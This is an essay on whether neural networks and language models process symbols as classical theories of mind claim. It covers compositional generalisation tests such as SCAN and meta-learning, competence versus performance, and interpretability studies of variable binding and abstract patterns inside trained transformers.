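His example was a network that he and Mary Riley had built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. Its connections encoded many weak preferences for combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow, but nobody had written Ohm's law into it as a rule. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always found the right answer, "as though the model had those laws written down inside it". With less time it made more mistakes. When given contradictory information, it settled on the state that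 satisfied as many of the preferences as possible, whereas a simple logical program can deduce anything from a contradiction.

Both reconciliations involve levels, but Smolensky's claim is stronger. He held that symbolic rules roughly describe the steps a network takes to reach its answer, much as Newton's laws roughly describe motions that quantum theory describes more exactly. His circuit network made its main decisions in essentially the order that a symbolic program would have drawn its inferences. Griffiths and colleagues need only claim that a symbolic system specifies the right answers, which could be true even if the network's intermediate steps look nothing like symbolic ones.

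Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, in a commentary published with Smolensky's article, objected that if the two theories describe different levels, they don't conflict, and if they do conflict, talk of levels is misleading. Smolensky answered that Newtonian and quantum mechanics conflict, strictly speaking, and that physicists still need both. Stephen Stich thought a better comparison was caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat and gave up when they explained heat by the motion of molecules. Whether symbols are more like Newton's laws or caloric depends on how closely symbolic rules match what goes on in the network.

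### Three networks that add

In his reply to the commentaries, Smolensky distinguished three ways a network can relate to a symbolic theory. In *implementation*, the theory exactly describes everything the network does at the theory's own level. In *approximation*, which he called refinement, the theory is nearly right under certain conditions, and the network's workings explain why it holds there and fails elsewhere. In *elimination*, the theory has no systematic relation to the network's workings, so it doesn't help explain what the network does.

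Three imaginary networks show the difference. The symbolic theory is the method of addition taught at school, in which you add the columns from right to left and carry 1 whenever a column comes to ten or more.

The *exact* network has a carry unit that is always fully on or fully off, and every step of the school method corresponds to a step in the network.

The *leaky* network also works column by column, but its carry weakens as it travels. A new carry has a strength of 1 and loses 0.15 each time it moves a column to the left. The network adds the incoming carry to the digits in the column, rounds the total and writes down the last digit. A column whose digits add up to 9 passes on the carry it received at its weakened strength. In 1,999 + 1, the carry reaches the tens at 0.85, the hundreds at 0.70 and the thousands at 0.55. There 1 + 0.55 rounds to 2, and the answer is 2,000. In 19,999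 + 1, the carry moves one column further and weakens to 0.40. Since 1.40 rounds to 1, the network outputs 10,000.

The *interpolating* network stores many sums with their answers and blends the answers to the most similar ones, without columns or carries. For 47 + 38, it might average 84 and 86, the answers to 46 + 38 and 48 + 38, and get 85.

| Network | Relation to the school method | 1,999 + 1 | 19,999 + 1 | Effect of restoring a faded carry to full strength |
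|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Implementation | 2,000 | 20,000 | None, because carries never fade |
| Leaky | Approximation | 2,000 | 10,000 | Corrects the mistake |
| Interpolating | Elimination | 2,000 | 19,998 | There is no carry to restore |

A test of ordinary sums might not distinguish these networks, since all three could get full marks. Their mistakes are more informative. The leaky network goes wrong only when a carry has to travel far, and then its answer is off by a power of ten. The interpolating network's mistakes are near misses, at least among numbers like those it has stored. Examining the networks' internal workings is more informative still. If a researcher sets a carry to half strength, the exact network treats it as a 1 or a 0 at the next step, while the leaky network passes on the weakened value.

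The leaky network also shows what Smolensky meant when he said that networks approach symbolic systems in the limit. If a carry lost only 0.01 per column, it would still count after crossing 49 columns. As the leak shrinks, the school method accurately describes how the network does longer and longer sums, but the description is exact only when there is no leak.

McCoy and colleagues ran something like the test in the table's last column on a real language model, GPT-OSS. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's internal state at the full stop. Its accuracy was 0.71 on the model's real states. When they replaced those states with tidied versions that had an exactly symbolic structure, accuracy rose to 0.96, even though the separate network had been trained only on real states. They conclude that the model's states are approximately symbolic, and they adopt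 Smolensky's position, which he called limitivism. When they edited the model's symbols directly, its behaviour changed as they predicted about 90 per cent of the time.

The missing 10 per cent is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have described some of the symbols wrongly. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.96 is harder to explain that way, but it shows how a second network reads the states. GPT-OSS itself might clean them up in its later layers, as a digital circuit corrects a slightly low voltage, which would make it closer to the exact network than to the leaky one.

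### Why classicists regard this as defeat

All three networks add, so arithmetic correctly describes the problem each one solves, but the interpolating network does not use the school method. Classicists object to the settlement of 2025 on the same grounds. The language of thought was a claim about how people solve problems when they reason and speak, and nobody ever denied that logic and grammar describe those problems. In a passage that the computer scientist Jacob Andreas quotes in lecture slides (Andreas (2020)), Fodor and Pylyshyn defined the architecture of the mind as a set of basic operations and resources "whose domain and range are the representational states of the organism". They compared it to the contents of a computer's user manual. A classicist who accepts that symbols belong only to the computational level has given up the claim about how people solve these problems.

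This fairly describes what classicists would give up under the settlement, but the 2025 argument doesn't yet require them to accept it. The argument removes some evidence for symbolic procedures without supplying evidence against them, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. They say classicists could still defend their view by finding new kinds of evidence or by showing that networks implement symbolic systems to produce these abilities.

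Russin and colleagues argue that a network with the right behaviour could be implementing symbols but need not be, whereas some classicists treat it as already established that it is. Counting every system that behaves systematically as classical would guarantee the classicists' conclusion, but only by making their theory trivial. Millière made a similar objection about the language of thought. Classicists can accept that a network learned its symbols, however. *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a reply in Noema to an essay by Yann LeCun and Browning, separates the question of how a system arises from how it works once it has developed.

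Recent work has also made the division between levels less clear. McCoy, who is an author of *Whither symbols* (2025), and colleagues give symbols "a central role in defining the algorithmic and representational structure of neural networks" in a later study of GPT-OSS, though only as an approximation. This puts symbols back at the level from which *Whither symbols* had removed them. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, reaches a similar position from the study of the brain. He argues that the evidence about neural hardware rules out Fodor's version of the language of thought hypothesis. In the version he thinks the evidence best supports, some brain states have a structure partly like that of language, but they encode information non-digitally and the processes they take part in respond to much besides that structure.

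If people are like this, neither side is entirely right. Classicists would be right that thoughts have language-like parts and that these parts matter to how we think, but wrong that the rules for handling them are exact.

### Who made the symbols

A different objection concerns the training data. The people who first developed English, algebra and programming languages had no such data to learn from. If networks show human-like abilities only after learning from what people have produced with symbols, they may explain how such abilities pass from one mind to another, but not how people first acquired them. The classicist can explain this by saying that people invented public symbols because they already thought in private ones.

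The objection is persuasive partly because it uses an ambiguous phrase. Griffiths and colleagues describe the training data as "generated by symbolic systems". This is true of strings that a computer produces from a formal grammar. But people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and whether human minds are symbolic systems is the point in dispute. If the phrase means that symbol-processing minds wrote the text, accepting it means accepting the classicist's view. If it means only that a grammar describes the text's patterns well, minds that work like networks could have written the text.

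Griffiths and colleagues can also reply that symbolic systems are part of human experience "both within and across lifespans". Every child today learns from people who already have a language, and in this respect is in much the same position as the network. This does not explain how the first symbolic systems arose. A language could have become more regular over many generations without any single mind containing the finished system, but Griffiths and colleagues do not develop such an account.

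Smolensky proposed a reason why people would make exact rules even if they don't think in them. A law or a scientific formula has to be available to everyone, give the same result whoever applies it, and be usable by a beginner. Written rules meet those needs, so we can explain their exactness by what a community requires rather than by how people think. He also sketched how a network could use such rules. A network that understood language could memorise instructions, recall each one in the right situation and carry them out one at a time. With practice, its connections would produce the answer directly, before it had time to recall the rule.

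His sketch works better for algebra and law than for language, because it assumes the ability to understand language. There is also some evidence that people's sensitivity to structure does not come from exposure to formal symbols. Russin and colleagues note that people recognise nested structure in sentences, and regularities in geometric shapes, without any schooling in them. McCoy and colleagues concede that the symbolic structure they found may depend on training data from symbolic systems, and that learning from as little data as people do may require some predisposition towards symbols.

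Part of the research agenda that Griffiths and colleagues propose bears directly on this objection, because it calls for networks that learn from roughly what a child experiences. By their figures, a human learner needs roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. Researchers have trained networks on that smaller amount of text, and on video from cameras that children wore on their heads, but these networks do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. If a network acquired such abilities without training on computer code or formal languages, that would weaken the claim that networks depend on such material. It would not explain the origin of language, since the speech that children hear also comes from people who already have language.

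The rest of the agenda concerns how people and networks produce their answers. Griffiths and colleagues call for researchers to compare people's errors, reaction times, confidence and explanations with those of networks on tasks unlike anything in the training data. They also want researchers to find out how networks represent symbols internally, and philosophers to say when one system counts as implementing another. Finally, they want models that predict people's behaviour in detail, including language models further trained on the results of psychology experiments. This last project raises the question of how closely a model's workings must resemble people's for it to behave as they do, which they leave open.

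## Whether networks recombine what they have learned as people do

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, people will easily combine familiar words and ideas in new ways, and networks without symbols will not. For about thirty years, most of the evidence about people came from thought experiments, while tests of small networks gave mixed results. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist, and Marco Baroni, a linguist, then tested modern networks on tasks designed to require recombination, and later gave one such task to people.

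### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to translate commands in a small artificial language, SCAN, into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language's thirteen words form 20,910 commands, and someone who has worked out what "twice" does to one verb can apply it to every other. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were later replaced by transformers. They trained each of 180 designs from scratch on some of the commands and tested it on the rest.

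| Commands in the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words, after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words, after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random test shows that the networks did more than memorise. After training on only 4 per cent of the language, one of them carried out about 93 per cent of new commands correctly. The "jump" test follows the form Gareth Evans proposed, in which a learner meets a new word in one setting and has to use it in others. The networks had been trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and had learned "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice".

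The networks did much better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so they had been trained on it in combination with other actions. JUMP had appeared only alone. Inside the network, the pattern for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but the pattern for "jump" was not close to any other. A learner that had found the rule would have needed one example at most, whereas the networks improved gradually with further examples. After eight different combinations with "jump", the best network got 38 per cent of the others right, and after thirty-two it got 88 per cent.

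Even the successes had odd gaps. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that no mind has gaps like this.

The "jump" test may require too much, however. A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own has no evidence that it belongs with "walk" and "run". People assume it does because they already speak a language with verbs, and these networks had no such background. Lake and Baroni conceded that the test was arguably "too opaque for a computational model". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

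Lake and Baroni, with João Loula, then devised tests that only rearranged familiar words, such as "jump around right" for a network trained on all three words in other commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, did better than recurrent ones. But the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggested that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

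### A network that practises learning languages

A network trained on only one language cannot learn what languages have in common. In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many learning environments with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 learning problems, each with its own miniature language of nonsense words.

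In each problem, the network receives example instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. Backpropagation then adjusts its weights in the usual way. "Dax" might mean red in one problem, blue in the next and "repeat twice" in a third, so it helps the network to learn a general procedure for working out meanings from the examples and combining them, rather than to store a meaning for "dax" in its weights. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network a new language, which they also gave to people.

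The outputs are rows of coloured discs. Lake and Baroni shuffled the words and colours for each participant, but one version of the language looks like this:

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | Each stands for one colour | dax → red; wif → green; lug → blue; zup → yellow |
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | Puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
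| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → blue red |

The instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug" divides at "kiki", which the examples show applies last. The left part, "wif blicket dax", gives green red green, and the right part, "lug", gives blue. "Kiki" puts the right part first, so the answer is blue green red green. "Zup" has the same role as "jump" in the earlier test. The examples show it only by itself, so anyone who answers "zup fep" with three yellow discs has applied the rule for "fep" to a word they had never seen with it.

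Twenty-five people studied fourteen examples, which stayed on the screen, and then responded to ten new instructions. They gave exactly the right row of discs 80.7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, even if the guesser knew that the answer had two discs. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5 per cent right. These figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because Lake and Baroni left out five people who failed attention checks and any answers from people who had failed to reproduce the examples.

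People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, the person gave one disc for each word, as if "fep" were a colour too. People also commonly kept the discs in the order of the words, for example by answering "dax kiki lug" with red blue. In a separate experiment, twenty-nine people guessed the meanings of such instructions without any examples, and most followed the same two habits. Almost all also gave each instruction a different answer.

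Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times and analysed the most systematic result. When it gave its likeliest answer to each instruction, it got everything right. They also drew answers at random in proportion to the probabilities the network gave them, which allows for the variation one finds among people:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
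| Share of all errors with one disc per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that keep the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The score on the new language is an achievement, because the same transformer, trained in the ordinary way on the fourteen examples alone, got none of the ten instructions right. Practice therefore gave a standard network an ability that its design did not supply. On SCAN's "jump" test, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

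The resemblance to human errors is less impressive, because Lake and Baroni trained it into the network. In a fifth of the training cases, the "correct" output was a deliberate mistake, either one disc per word or a rule with its parts swapped. They chose that fraction to match people's accuracy. They also compared several models by the probability each gave to people's answers, on a logarithmic scale where scores nearer zero are better. The network scored −358. A symbolic model that applied the rules with random slips scored −539, but one that applied them with the same two human mistakes scored −357. People's behaviour on this task therefore does not favour the network over symbols. The network did predict people's guesses in the experiment without examples much better than the symbolic model, but for that comparison it had trained on other participants' guesses, and the symbolic model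 could not learn further habits from them.

Lake and Baroni also reported that the network got everything wrong on SCAN's test of longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another standard test. They concluded that meta-learning works when a new problem resembles those the network has practised, but that it will not by itself enable a standard network to solve other kinds of problem. They added that no child practises on 100,000 artificial grammars, though children do get better at learning words with experience.

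### The re-test

Ten instructions are a small sample of what the language allows. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the same examples but generated a hundred new instructions at random. They used the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, because it generalised best, and tested it on every instruction with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

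Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one instruction closely, which in the vocabulary above would be "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep". The left part gives green yellow green, the right part gives yellow yellow yellow, and "kiki" swaps them. The network answered correctly in 46 per cent of the assignments, yet it had mastered a very similar instruction from the original study, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". They compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

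The two instructions are less alike than that comparison suggests. The answer to the original one is six yellow discs, so a network could put the parts in the wrong order, or group the words wrongly, and still get it right. This weakens the contrast between the two, but it also makes the original instruction a poor test of whether the network had understood "kiki".

Accuracy also depended on which colour the examples showed only in isolation. It was 62 per cent when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. Lake, whom Goodale and Mascarenhas consulted, suggested shuffling the examples in case one particular order had caused the errors. Overall accuracy then rose to 64 per cent, but it was still only 41 per cent for yellow, compared with 76 per cent for red. The rules don't depend on the order of the examples or the choice of colour, so neither would affect the accuracy of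 a system that followed the rules.

A further experiment replaced the "three" in "repeat three times" with other numbers. In training, every function had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably towards eight, but it could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. A limit on how many discs it could output would not explain the failure at one. It even failed to copy an answer from the examples when the answer fell outside the training range. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without rules of length four, the networks could not reliably apply such rules afterwards, even though they had practised with rules of lengths three and five.

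The failure at nine does the least damage to the 2023 claim, because Lake and Baroni had already said that the network would not cope with problems unlike those it had practised, and this result confirms it. The gap at four is more damaging, because someone who can repeat a thing three times and five times already knows how to repeat it four times. The uneven scores on the hundred instructions are worse still, because every instruction used the rules and words of the language that the network had supposedly mastered.

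The re-test used a network that is tiny by current standards, and a larger one with more varied practice might not have these gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not give the new instructions to people. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and say that those who defend the method should find out. People would certainly make some mistakes, since they made them on about a fifth of the original instructions, but it would be surprising if they found yellow harder than green. In a review written with Griffiths and others before the re-test appeared, Lake took a more modest position than in 2023, saying that a gap in compositionality between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before" (Griffiths and colleagues).

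### Large models

Ordinary training might give large language models the practice that Lake and Baroni's network needed. Russin and colleagues present findings suggesting that learning to predict text works as a kind of meta-learning. This is plausible because a story introduces characters with new names, and a manual defines terms that it then uses in new combinations. To predict the rest of the text, a model must learn each name or term from a few uses.

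The early evidence was mixed. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, got 58 per cent on the disc task without special training, well below people. Goodale and Mascarenhas take this as a sign that broad experience does not produce systematic behaviour. But 58 per cent is far above chance on a made-up language, and the 2026 models that prove theorems are much more capable than GPT-4. Results for models that generate pictures are also mixed. Griffiths and colleagues note that such a model can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but that models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or falter when a request combines many properties.

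How long a network trains matters, as well as what it trains on. Millière reports that networks that keep training long after they have mastered their training data can start to generalise much better to sentences that depend on hierarchical structure. A network that fails after ordinary training might therefore still succeed after longer training.

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed at simple tasks, so researchers began to measure how consistently they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order, which requires finding each letter by its position, linking it to its colour and keeping the results in sequence. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per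 cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a family counted as passed only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. All five could solve every family when allowed four tries, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them reliably.

Consistency across variants is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity, since a model that solves one variant and fails the next has the kind of gap they thought minds do not have. But the fall from about 97 to 86 per cent is not in itself evidence of such gaps, because occasional random slips also make a run of correct answers less likely than a single one. With a 97 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of four successes in a row is 89 per cent, and of sixteen in a row 61 per cent. An accountant who adds correctly 97 per cent of the time will probably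 make a mistake in a long column of sums, but we do not conclude that she lacks the rule for addition.

Two features of the exam also limit what it shows about recombination. First, about 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from tasks of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model that misreads the colour of a letter may still combine correctly what it has read. Second, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that people can easily solve and that at least one of five models had failed at least once. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in models, but a test built from tasks that models find easy and people get wrong would make people look unreliable. It might include sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

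### Ability and the conditions of the test

A network that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or it may have the ability and fail for some other reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on this distinction between competence and performance when they discussed people. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of someone who still knows how to read when their view is blocked.

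The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Machines that reach human accuracy also fail in strange ways that people do not, and he asked when such failures reflect a deep difference in ability and when they are superficial. The answer depends partly on how experimenters give the task. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his point as a warning that people and machines may take nominally the same test under different conditions. It also cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do.

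Millière gives the example of sentences with clauses inside clauses. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and co-workers reported that transformers such as GPT-2 handled deeply nested sentences worse than people did, and suggested that the design of these models limits them. But the people had received instructions, examples, training and feedback, while GPT-2 had no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen later put comparable examples before the test sentences, language models did better than people, even on the hardest sentences.

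Test conditions can also make a model look better than it is. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on a standard test of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the test's stories that kept their main point, and the model failed. Children who pass the standard version usually understand something about other people's minds, so psychologists can use it to measure that understanding. A model may have been trained on many discussions of the test, so the same score does not show that it understands other minds.

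The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that researchers are far more alert to mistakes of the second kind. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* he points out that critics examine a machine's performance carefully but seldom look as hard at the human performance they compare it with. He calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhumans against an exaggerated idea of human ability. It leads people to attribute a human error to tiredness or distraction, but a similar error by a machine to a lack of understanding.

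The disc task offers plenty of opportunity for this. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a human ability can be systematic even if particular uses of it are not. For instance, someone's bad experience with a man called Bill might affect how she reacts to sentences about him. But they count the network's errors as failures of the ability itself. Treating the two differently is fair only if there is independent evidence that something interfered in the human case and not in the network's.

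One way to find out is to remove the suspected interference. Pencil and paper can do this for people faced with complicated sentences, and networks sometimes recover too. In the SCAN test of longer sequences, the networks may have failed because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni gave them the correct length of each answer, the best network's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. Stopping at the wrong point therefore accounted for much of its failure, but it still got about 40 per cent of the answers wrong. Shuffling the examples in the re-test also produced a partial recovery. Nobody has identified an interfering factor that would explain why the network did so much worse with yellow, and until someone does, the simplest explanation is that it had not fully learned the rule.

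The examples stayed on the screen, so limited memory, the usual excuse for people, cannot explain many of the errors. A better explanation is that some people followed a wrong rule consistently. Someone who gives one disc for every word, for instance, may have concluded that every word names a colour. That person would be wrong about the language but would be thinking as systematically as someone who got everything right. To tell a wrong rule from an incomplete one, researchers would have to check whether each person's errors are consistent with one another, and then do the same for the network.

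### Errors that people and models share

When people and models make the same kind of error, it is harder to excuse it in only one of them. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared how people and models decide what follows from a statement, judge whether an argument with two premises is valid, and solve a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason.

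In Wason's puzzle, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, nearly everyone correctly chooses beer and 16, although the logic is the same.

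Dasgupta and colleagues found content effects of this kind in both people and models on all three kinds of problem. Critics who cite the models' errors as proof that they only associate words and do not reason would have to conclude that people do not reason either. A classicist who attributes people's errors to interference from their beliefs needs a further reason not to say the same of a model. Performance under better conditions does not distinguish the two, since trained people and current models can both reason from form.

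People and models may be swayed by content for different reasons. A language model learns from text that people wrote, including many bad arguments that the writers found convincing, so it may have copied the human bias. It may also favour believable conclusions because it is trained mainly to predict text, and believable sentences are more common in text. In people, the bias may instead come from a habit of checking a conclusion against what they know before, or instead of, checking the argument.

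Comparing errors problem by problem might separate these explanations, which overall accuracy cannot do. Researchers could test whether the same problems mislead people and models, including problems on unfamiliar subjects that people are unlikely to have argued about in writing. They could also give people less time and models fewer written steps. If both changes increased errors on the same problems, copying alone would be a poor explanation, because there is no obvious reason for a copied mistake to depend on how much work the model does before it answers.

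## What has been found inside trained networks

A researcher can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network, change any part of it and run the same input again, which no one can do with a living brain. Researchers therefore don't have to guess from a network's errors how it reached an answer. The hard part is interpreting the activity. In the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined, each layer produces between 1,600 and 5,376 unlabeled numbers for every token.

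### Reading activity and changing it

The simplest method is decoding. Researchers run many sentences through a network, save the activity at one layer, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a property of each sentence from that activity, such as whether its subject is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains that information. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers in the hidden layers and warn that detecting information does not explain how the network uses it.

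A network might not use the information that a probe can read from it. Suppose a hidden unit is on when the subject is plural and off when it is singular, but every weight leading out of the unit is zero. A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from that unit, yet switching the unit off doesn't change the output.

To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the network's activity and watch the output. In patching, they run the network on "the dogs near the tree", save the activity at one place, and insert it at the same place during a run on "the dog near the tree". If the network now continues with "are" instead of "is", the activity at that place affects which verb it produces. A patch may also carry other information, so a good experiment uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. In ablation, researchers switch a component off to see whether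 the network still performs the task.

### A network that learns to follow variables

A conventional computer binds a variable to a value by storing the value in memory, with the variable's name serving as the address. Transformers have no built-in operation for this. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer, with about 38 million weights, on a task that seems to need such an operation.

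The network reads programs of seventeen lines. Each line except the last sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the last line contains the letter whose value the network must find. A program might include b = 8, q = b and z = q, scattered among irrelevant lines such as k = 3, and have z in its last line. The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps. Other programs take one, two or four steps.

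During the first 800 steps of training, the network learned only that the answer is always a digit, and it got about 12 per cent of programs right. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the network had learned a shortcut, giving the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to begin near the top of a program. From about step 14,000, accuracy rose sharply again as the network learned to follow the chain. By the end of training, at step 105,400, accuracy was above 99.9 per cent regardless of the chain's length or the answer's position.

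To trace the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain, say from 8 to 5, and patched activity from a run on the altered program into a run on the original. The patches that made the network answer 5 were at positions along the chain. The digit began at the "8" in b = 8, moved to the "b" in q = b around the sixth and seventh layers, then to the "q" in z = q around the seventh and eighth, and from there to the final line. Particular attention heads, the parallel comparisons a transformer makes in each layer, carried out each move, and one head took part in two of them.

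Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of numbers at every position. This list, called the residual stream, can therefore store information for later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that their network uses the stream as an addressable memory. Digits and variable names occupy separate subspaces. Swapping only the digit subspace between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name subspace did so 87 per cent.

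The network kept using its shortcut when the answer was on the first line. The digit still went straight to the end of the program at an early layer, and the network followed the chain only where the shortcut would have failed. Someone who checked only its answers would find almost all of them correct and would not notice that it had two procedures. The account of the chain-following procedure is also incomplete, because in programs that needed four steps the trail largely disappeared after the second link, although the network answered them correctly. Each link also takes the digit further up a stack of only twelve layers, so the network could not follow a very long chain this way, whereas a conventional program could follow a chain of any length.

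### An ABA pattern in a large language model

A network trained only on programs develops something like an interpreter, which is perhaps unsurprising. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in a general-purpose language model, Llama3-70B. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "lamp frog lamp", "brick tea brick" and "cloud nail". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word should be "cloud"; other prompts used ABB. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on associations between them, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind with seven-month-old infants in 1999, and others have cited the results as evidence that people process symbols.

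Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head at work, in this order:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", the query matches the key of the first "lamp". The value that the head brings back mostly carries the earlier word's position in the example and little about the word itself. What arrives is therefore roughly "same as the first item", which amounts to labelling the second "lamp" as an A. The second "brick" gets the same label.
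- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the next word is due. They give most weight to the last item of each complete example. Both items carry the label A, so the heads predict another A.
- *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, turn the label back into a word. They match A with the first item of the unfinished example and copy what is there, which is "cloud".

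A second prompt can test whether the early heads pass on the label or only the word. It reads "frog lamp lamp", "tea brick brick" and "nail cloud". The complete examples end in the same words as in the prompt above, and the right answer is still "cloud", but the pattern is now ABB, so the final "lamp" is a B instead of an A. If the early heads passed on only the word, patching their output at the final "lamp" and "brick" from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt would change nothing. If they pass on the label, the patch should make the model treat the ABA prompt as ABB and favour "nail", which is not the right answer to either prompt. Patching the early heads did shift the model towards "nail", and so did patching the middle heads at the end of the prompt.

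Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. As Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had that effect only when hardly any heads were left. The middle heads were also not simply the familiar type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it, since a head's score on a test for that ability was almost unrelated to its importance here (a correlation of 0.13).

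The output of the early and middle heads depended mainly on the label but also partly on the word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this partial dependence on the word could explain the content effects in language models, and they think the brain may also process symbols only approximately, since people show content effects too.

### What kind of training produces variables

Yang and colleagues could not tell why Llama3-70B had developed these heads, because the model was already trained. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, and varied both the training data and the network design.

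Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the network gave the answer that the opposite pattern requires after they adjusted its activity. To find the adjustment, they averaged the network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and took the difference between the averages. They added this difference to the activity for new ABA prompts and subtracted it for new ABB prompts. If a network represents the pattern separately from the words, this one adjustment should work whatever the words are.

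| What varied in training | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Nearly 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of patterns (100-word vocabulary) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words that always had the same role | About 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

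The last row resembles the problem with "jump" in the SCAN tests, where a network had to use a word in new settings after seeing it in only one. If some words are always A and the rest always B, a network can learn which words go with which role without needing a variable. Networks trained this way answered new prompts accurately as long as the words kept their usual roles. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary handled the reversal.

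The network could also answer correctly long before it used variables. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it first solved new prompts by a method that left the flip rate low, and the rate rose sharply only after much more training. As with the shortcut in the variable-binding network, good performance did not reliably show which mechanism the network was using.

The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, but flip rates stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. Even a plain layered network with no attention reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps to master the task.

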